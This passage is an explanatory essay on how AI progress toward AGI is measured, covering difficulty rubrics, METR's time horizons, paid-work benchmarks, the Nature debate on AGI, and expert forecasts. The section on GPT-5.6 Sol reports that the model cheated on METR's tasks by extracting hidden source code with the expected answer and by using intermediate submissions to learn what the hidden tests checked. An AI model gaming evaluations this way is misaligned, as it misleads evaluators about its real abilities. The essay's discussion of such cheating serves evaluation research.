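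An ability that every model lacks also has almost no effect on the index. For example, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 got any points for long-term memory storage in the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a benchmark measured only that ability and every model scored zero, the program would give the benchmark a high difficulty and barely change the models' index scores. The index could keep rising by 15 points a year while models still lacked the ability, even if it were the main obstacle to AGI.

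### Rating the tasks instead of the models

In the index, a benchmark is hard if AI models do badly on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead judge a task's difficulty by what it requires of whoever attempts it. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each running from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another covers how unusual a task is, because a model may have memorised a familiar question. The last covers how long a task takes, because it is harder to get ten easy sums all right than to get one right. A task can have different levels on different rubrics. For example, a classic psychological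 puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, because rating them all by hand would have been very expensive. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a single set of ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This suggests that GPT-4o applies the levels in much the same way as people do. It doesn't show that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

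They then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, and its average score on the questions used to measure this was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also wouldn't change when new models came out, whereas Epoch AI says old models' values on its index may shift slightly as it adds data.

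The ratings also show what benchmarks actually test. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. A model could fail it because it lacked knowledge and look as if it couldn't reason.

The method should be judged mainly by how well it predicts which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success on a question from its 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared this program with a language model that they had trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. The table covers pairs of questions in which the model got one right and one wrong, and shows how often each predictor gave the higher chance of success to the correctly answered question. Random guessing would do so 50% of the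 time.

| What was new to the predictor | Using the ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 84% | 84% |
| Whole tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Whole benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

The ratings help most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. Once the questions have ratings, training the predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop, while training the language model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

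The accuracy fell most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 85% on new questions to 71% on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 88% to 83% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of very hard questions. Few were above level 5, and the best models still got many of the level 5 questions right. They propose adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Models have improved a lot since this study, so the shortage must be worse now.

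These scales don't have a mark for AGI either, but they could help someone define one. Researchers could rate the tasks in an accountant's or a nurse's working week and see which of them demand more than a model can do. The resulting list of specific shortfalls would come closer to measuring the distance to AGI than a single index value does. However, Zhou and colleagues rated only benchmark questions, and their rubrics cover only text, so they would be of little use for rating physical tasks such as finding a vein.

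## Can human working time or paid work serve as the unit?

The tasks in an accountant's or a nurse's week have little in common except that they take time and somebody pays for them. Hours and wages are familiar units, and unlike the difficulty scores in a combined index, they don't depend on which AI models exist. Several groups have therefore tried to measure AI systems by the human work they can do.

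The best-known attempt comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure does not include the model's own working time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

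### From working time to a curve

METR needed tasks of very different lengths because GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while the models of 2025 could write whole programs. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newer models, so METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest tasks take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds. One of the longer tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by making it run on a graphics processor.

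METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
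2. The model attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two.
4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same S shape as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. It can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

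*odds of success = (h / t)^b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1.

### Claude Opus 4.5, step by step

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the curve relating success to task length. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so 4 = (289/27)^*b*, which makes *b* about 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

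| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Success rates fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours, but it should fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and complete a third of 16-hour tasks.

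The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with these systems is reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate can't be trusted because 99% is too far from the two points used to draw the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

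A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are all about the same length, so something other than length must make some of them much harder for the model.

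### Is twice the horizon twice the ability?

Minutes form a ratio scale, so they allow claims that one task is several times as long as another, which an index with an arbitrary zero doesn't. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) compares GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, with GPT-5, which managed tasks of about three hours. He concludes that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" (his quotation marks).

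A task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator no noticeable time, while a person can see in a second that a friend is upset. METR avoids one version of this problem by counting only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

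The ratio between two models' time horizons also depends on the success rate required. At 50%, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes, 1.7 times the 173 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Decoder reports that at 80%, Opus 4.5 did about as well as older models.

The measurement also depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed or repaired some faulty ones, and remeasured some of the same models.

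| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 | 26 times | 61 times |
| Opus 4.5 compared with GPT-5 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

The models hadn't changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new figures fall within the wide error ranges of the old ones. But anyone who had written that GPT-5 was 26 times as capable as GPT-4 would have had to more than double that figure a few months later. Unlike a length in metres, a time horizon depends on the particular tasks used to measure it, and METR says it chose the new ones without rigid selection criteria.

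### How fast the horizon grows

The original study found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The new tasks leave that long-run figure unchanged but make recent progress look faster. From 2024 on, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. Over a year, those rates amount to about tenfold and seventeenfold growth.

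METR thinks its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires don't know the project they are working on. Doubling times have an advantage over the horizons themselves here, because if every task really took half as long, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same.

This works only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. If METR overestimates human times by more for long tasks than for short ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does. This error would be hard to notice, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

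### When the tasks run out

METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails in order to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As models began to solve the longest tasks, the upper end of the estimates became very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR recalled an estimate of 14.5 hours and told Lee that one task more or fewer might have changed it to 8 or 20.

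In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a typical benchmark saturates, scores bunch together near 100%, whereas scores on METR's tasks spread out and become much less informative.

Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

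A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. The horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

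| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for judging whether the work is usable. But this may underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from Sol's scores on other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

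In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of these tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If this second-hand account is right, METR's scale now extends well beyond 16 hours, the point where it had stopped working in the spring.

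### Tidy tasks and real work

A more basic objection is that a week of METR's tasks isn't like a week at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin bases much of his case on differences that METR had already listed. A program scores every task, so the tasks can't leave much room for judgement. None involves another person or AI agent who might help, compete or change their mind. Few require sparing use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

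METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass its tests and still be something no colleague would accept, and METR's later work found that models' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Some of the new tasks from November call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One reason could be that developers can automatically reward a model in training for correct code or a correct proof, while success at choosing a research direction is harder to define and takes much longer to show.

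In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also tried to estimate horizons in other fields, including self-driving and using a computer's menus and windows, although the data for many of these are less reliable. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or more across all economically valuable tasks. A single figure for "AI" would therefore leave out most of what an employer wants to know.

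The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed more research tasks without help in October 2026 than in March, with success rising from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a METR-style curve through each month's two results, the 50% horizon rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, still far short of a working week. These figures are rough because two points can't show whether the curve fits. Agents also did much better at some kinds of task than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

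In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the charts mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

Some of that gap probably comes from differences in whose hours are counted. A two-hour task on METR's scale takes two hours for a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or new employee. Naam notes that a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume their own researchers, who know the code well, then ten hours on METR's scale could be one hour on theirs, and the gap would shrink to a factor of three or four. Human working time is therefore a fixed unit only when the worker is specified, and the same problem arises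 with any human baseline.

### Programs of any size

METR developed MirrorCode with Epoch AI, partly to address the shortage of long tasks. In this benchmark, a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a copy of the program it can run, so it can try any input and compare the original's behavior with that of its own version.

The benchmark's designers can make it harder just by choosing a larger program, in principle even the Linux kernel. The best models had failed to finish the hardest programs after reading and producing up to a billion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. But Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he expected them to succeed if they could use more tokens.

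MirrorCode extends the range of difficulty but can't extend METR's scale, because nobody has timed people on its programs. Adamczewski guesses that one of them would take a person several weeks, but calls that estimate "extremely speculative". MirrorCode also makes the tidiness problem worse. The original program defines exactly what the new one should do, so a model can always check how much is left, whereas an employee rarely has a finished copy of what the boss wants. Success on MirrorCode would show that a model can keep working for a very long time when someone has specified the work exactly.

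### Two tests of paid work, two answers

Researchers can test whether an AI system does paid work as well as people do, instead of measuring how long the work takes people. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. Another expert from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

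The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half the comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in about 40%. That December, OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of about 71% for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animated videos, small games and architectural plans. Each project took a freelancer nearly 30 hours on average. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded on under 2%.

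The two tests came out within weeks of each other, and GPT-5 matched people on about 40% of one and under 2% of the other. Better models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores don't describe AI in late 2026.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the tests count as a unit of work. A GDPval task is one piece of a job, and the prompt contains the information needed to do it. A freelance project has many parts, and a client may reject the whole project because one part is bad. If a project has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. GDPval also has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or audio.

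GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the idea that finding the information is a large part of the difficulty. In one task, a model must search about 2,000 files to work on the purchase of a snack company, much as a junior employee would. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that in November 2026 the best model completed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. But the designers sought long, valuable tasks that are hard for models, so the 12% depends on their choices as much as any other benchmark percentage does. Safety filters that block some requests also lowered certain models' scores in biology and cybersecurity.

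Human grading adds some noise, as experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a consistent bias, such as a preference for polished formatting that could favour the model every time. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow the score over the years. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists what appears to be a second, internal version of GDPval among the tests OpenAI used to launch GPT-6.2.

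### Dollars instead of hours

Both tests of paid work still report percentages, but METR has tried using money as the scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The AI would achieve more on a smaller budget and the person more on a larger one. The measure counts partial improvements, so it doesn't need a pass mark.

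METR tried paid work as the unit on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took a person around 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked on the same problem with a budget of up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

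The estimated cost of human work is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Money is also a less stable unit than time. If the price of computing halved, the expenditure horizon would rise even though no AI system had become more capable. This sensitivity to prices suits a company deciding whom to hire, but not someone judging progress toward AGI.

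### Would any of these show that AGI had arrived?

A time horizon has no maximum, so someone would have to choose the length that counts as AGI, along with a success rate and a range of tasks. They might require 80% success on month-long tasks in every occupation, but a week or a year would be as easy to defend as a month. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a system with a one-year horizon on them might still be unable to do ten-minute tasks in other fields.

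GDPval has a more natural threshold, parity with professionals, where experts prefer the model's work as often as they prefer the professional's. If 10% of comparisons are ties, the model reaches parity when it wins or ties 55% of the time, not 50%. But a model could reach parity by doing excellent work on half the tasks and disastrous work on the others, and no employer would keep a person who did that. GPT-5.2 had passed parity by December 2025, and few people concluded that AGI had arrived.

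A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would be much more impressive, and no single person could get it, since an animator, for example, can't usually draw up architectural plans as well as an architect. Even that score wouldn't cover physical work, managing people, or jobs that depend on years with the same clients.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Researchers could turn this into an endpoint that others can check by sampling paid work from the whole economy in proportion to spending. They would then test whether a system does more than half of it better than the people now paid to do it. The sample would have to come from a fixed date, because spending shifts as AI improves. Once an AI system can translate manuals for almost nothing, clients stop paying translators for them, and the money goes to work that AI still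 does badly. If researchers drew a new sample each year, a system could improve steadily without getting closer to half.

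## Why do informed people read the same results differently?

In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence. The journal later printed a reply by three researchers who thought machines did not. Both groups could see the same published results, so we can ask which parts of their disagreement a better test would resolve.

### The argument in Nature

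Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who writes for the University of California, they reject some common requirements. A system doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, since no person meets either standard. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or be smarter than people.

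Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers. The first is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad or PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think the leading language models have reached the first two.

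*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes people who infer intelligence from what a system does, as we do with other people, whose heads we can't look inside either. They say that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but they think we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

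In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject nearly every step of Chen and colleagues' argument. They say that Chen and colleagues have changed what AGI means, that benchmark scores are poor evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar situations, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour.

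### A dispute about the word

The complaint about meaning is a dispute over definition, so no test result can settle it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that economic definitions came later. They are right that Goertzel and the other early researchers cared about learning new tasks, but Gubrud, who used the phrase first, cared about replacing workers. They also cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an original standard. That doesn't fit well with their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour, because the formula scores agents only on the rewards they earn, not on how they earn them.

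Chen and colleagues say that requiring AGI to have motor skills shows a bias toward humans, and they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because they define AGI by the tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving. Listing the tasks that count could fix this inconsistency, and would require a decision but no new data.

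The phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" leaves a similar choice open. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. Anyone with the battery could check whether newer models still have that gap, but they would also have to decide how much it matters before saying whether a system with the gap can do "almost all" of what a person does.

### Do the scores carry over to new situations?

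Better measurement could help most with the second complaint, about benchmarks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key inputs were missing, which suggests they weren't using those inputs. The same models became unstable after minor changes to the test and gave fluent but faulty reasoning. If that is typical, a high score shows much less than Chen and colleagues think.

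Researchers could find out how typical it is by giving people and AI systems a familiar test and then an altered version, and seeing whose scores fall further. If the best systems' scores fell no further than people's across many kinds of task, this objection would be hard to maintain. If they fell much further, Chen and colleagues would have to explain why expert-level scores count as expert-level ability.

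Some of the other evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that gained a reputation for passing the Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. In 2014 it fooled about a third of its judges while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. GPT-4.5 did far better in a 2025 study, where judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The Turing test is also only the lowest of the three tiers.

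They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, so it can't show what AI systems can do now, and two of the studies they cite on automating tasks date from 2023. They add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, and find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But a firm can lose money for a year on a very bright graduate because nobody has worked out what she should do. Chen and colleagues answer that profit may result from intelligence but isn't part of it. That answer is fair if AGI is defined by cognitive ability but fails if it means doing most paid work, so the dispute about facts becomes a dispute about what AGI means.

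### What can behaviour prove?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection on Daily Nous, that no amount of good output can prove intelligence by itself. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

A better behavioural test couldn't settle this dispute over inference, because the table would pass that test too. Maudlin adds that language models show how an unintelligent system of practical size can produce mostly good answers. But the two sides disagree about whether those models are unintelligent.

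His other argument is more useful. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, he thinks it is reasonable to accept behaviour as evidence of intelligence in a person but ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce such behaviour. The stricter standard reflects what we know about these machines rather than prejudice against them.

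A shopper who worries about fake fruit can cut it open, and the equivalent for AI is to study how models produce their answers. Neither side can yet fully explain how they do. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* essay with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Evans made a similar point when he compared AI with Apollo.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate the gap between behaviour and process with a 1964 experiment. Pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold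 judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

The news study supports their point less than they suggest, because the difference showed up in behaviour once the researchers looked at confidence as well as ratings. Another reader on Daily Nous made a similar suggestion. A philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are shaky, and the reader bet that her doubts would match her actual mistakes, whereas an LLM's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers can test how well doubts match mistakes in both people and LLMs, and Burnell and colleagues already include this ability under metacognition in their list of faculties. So part of the apparent argument about hidden processes is about behaviour that few people have tested.

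The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether the *Nature* essay asks a good question. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This view fits the evidence better than either side's conclusion. People who want a single answer still have to choose a sense, as Goertzel did when Musser asked him about GPT-6 Astra in September. Goertzel said the model only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A critic who cared about breadth could accept all of that and still call Astra AGI.

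### Experts who expect AGI in 2050

Forecasts differ even more than verdicts on current systems. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters expect it in 2047.

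The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

The definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks that matter, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

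The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects its main milestone, the Automated Coder, within a few years. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system might be no good at nursing or law, so a forecaster could expect it in 2029 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

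The two groups still disagree about more than definitions. The AI Futures Project thinks that a company with an Automated Coder could speed up its own research and then quickly reach much broader abilities, but many people doubt this. METR (2025) ran a small pilot survey on the question with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI systems reached certain hypothetical milestones. This is a sensible way to separate the causes of disagreement. Everyone considers the same hypothetical results, so any difference in their answers must come from what they think those results imply.

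The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) explains that different assumptions about the horizon can give vastly different dates. The group therefore added evidence on how much AI speeds up work and on AI companies' revenue. Its dates moved only slightly earlier, but it felt somewhat more confident in them.

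### Clear questions still divide people

If vague definitions caused most of the disagreement, experts should agree fairly well on clearly defined questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a test, since most of its questions avoid the word AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives examples, such as when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips, or what share of the country's electricity AI will use by 2040. These questions use familiar units, and anyone can check the answers.

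*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast, and would remain even if the experts agreed with one another.

New evidence doesn't necessarily bring informed people closer to agreement. The institute asked panelists in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, although they all had access to the same news in between.

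Nobody has worked out exactly how much of the spread in AGI dates comes from measurement, how much from definitions and how much from views of what remains to be done. But wording alone can move a median date by decades, as it did in the survey that the RAND review reports. Even with the definition fixed, the median expert on the institute's panel puts 26 years between the date by which AGI is 25% likely and the date by which it is 75% likely. A better test of today's systems would narrow that range only if it also provided evidence about the obstacles ahead.

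### Were the experts too cautious?

Experts have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

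A note under that post points out how small the numbers were. The test had 15 problems. When the institute asked its question, the best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 then solved five. This was a fivefold increase in the best score, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. Careful readers could therefore disagree about how surprising the result was.

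The spring survey's forecast was also nearly met early. METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen around September 2027, so the experts evidently expected the trend to slow down or METR to have trouble measuring it. They couldn't learn whether the trend will continue just by measuring its past more exactly.

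Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate and sometimes too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close for two other tests. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some forecasters ignored the existing trend and assumed that a hard test would stay hard.

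An expert who underestimates benchmark gains may also be too cautious about AGI. But in 1949 the Bumper rocket could have beaten every forecast of its altitude, and orbit would still have been eight years away. How far those underestimates should move the 2050 date depends on whether benchmark gains lead to AGI, which people already disagreed about.

### A date that moved away as scores rose

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and anyone can submit a forecast. For "weakly general AI", one system has to pass a version of the Turing test, work out pronouns in Winograd sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice. The question about the "first general AI system" asks for more, including a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. These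 are the median dates:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | — |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although scores on nearly every benchmark rose. The passage of time without such a system would have pushed the date back even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic. In the August 2025 forecast, there was a 25% chance that the system would appear by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. By late July 2026, about 36% of that probability lay on dates that had already passed without the system appearing. Removing those dates moves the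 median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so the forecasters were, if anything, more optimistic than their earlier views implied.

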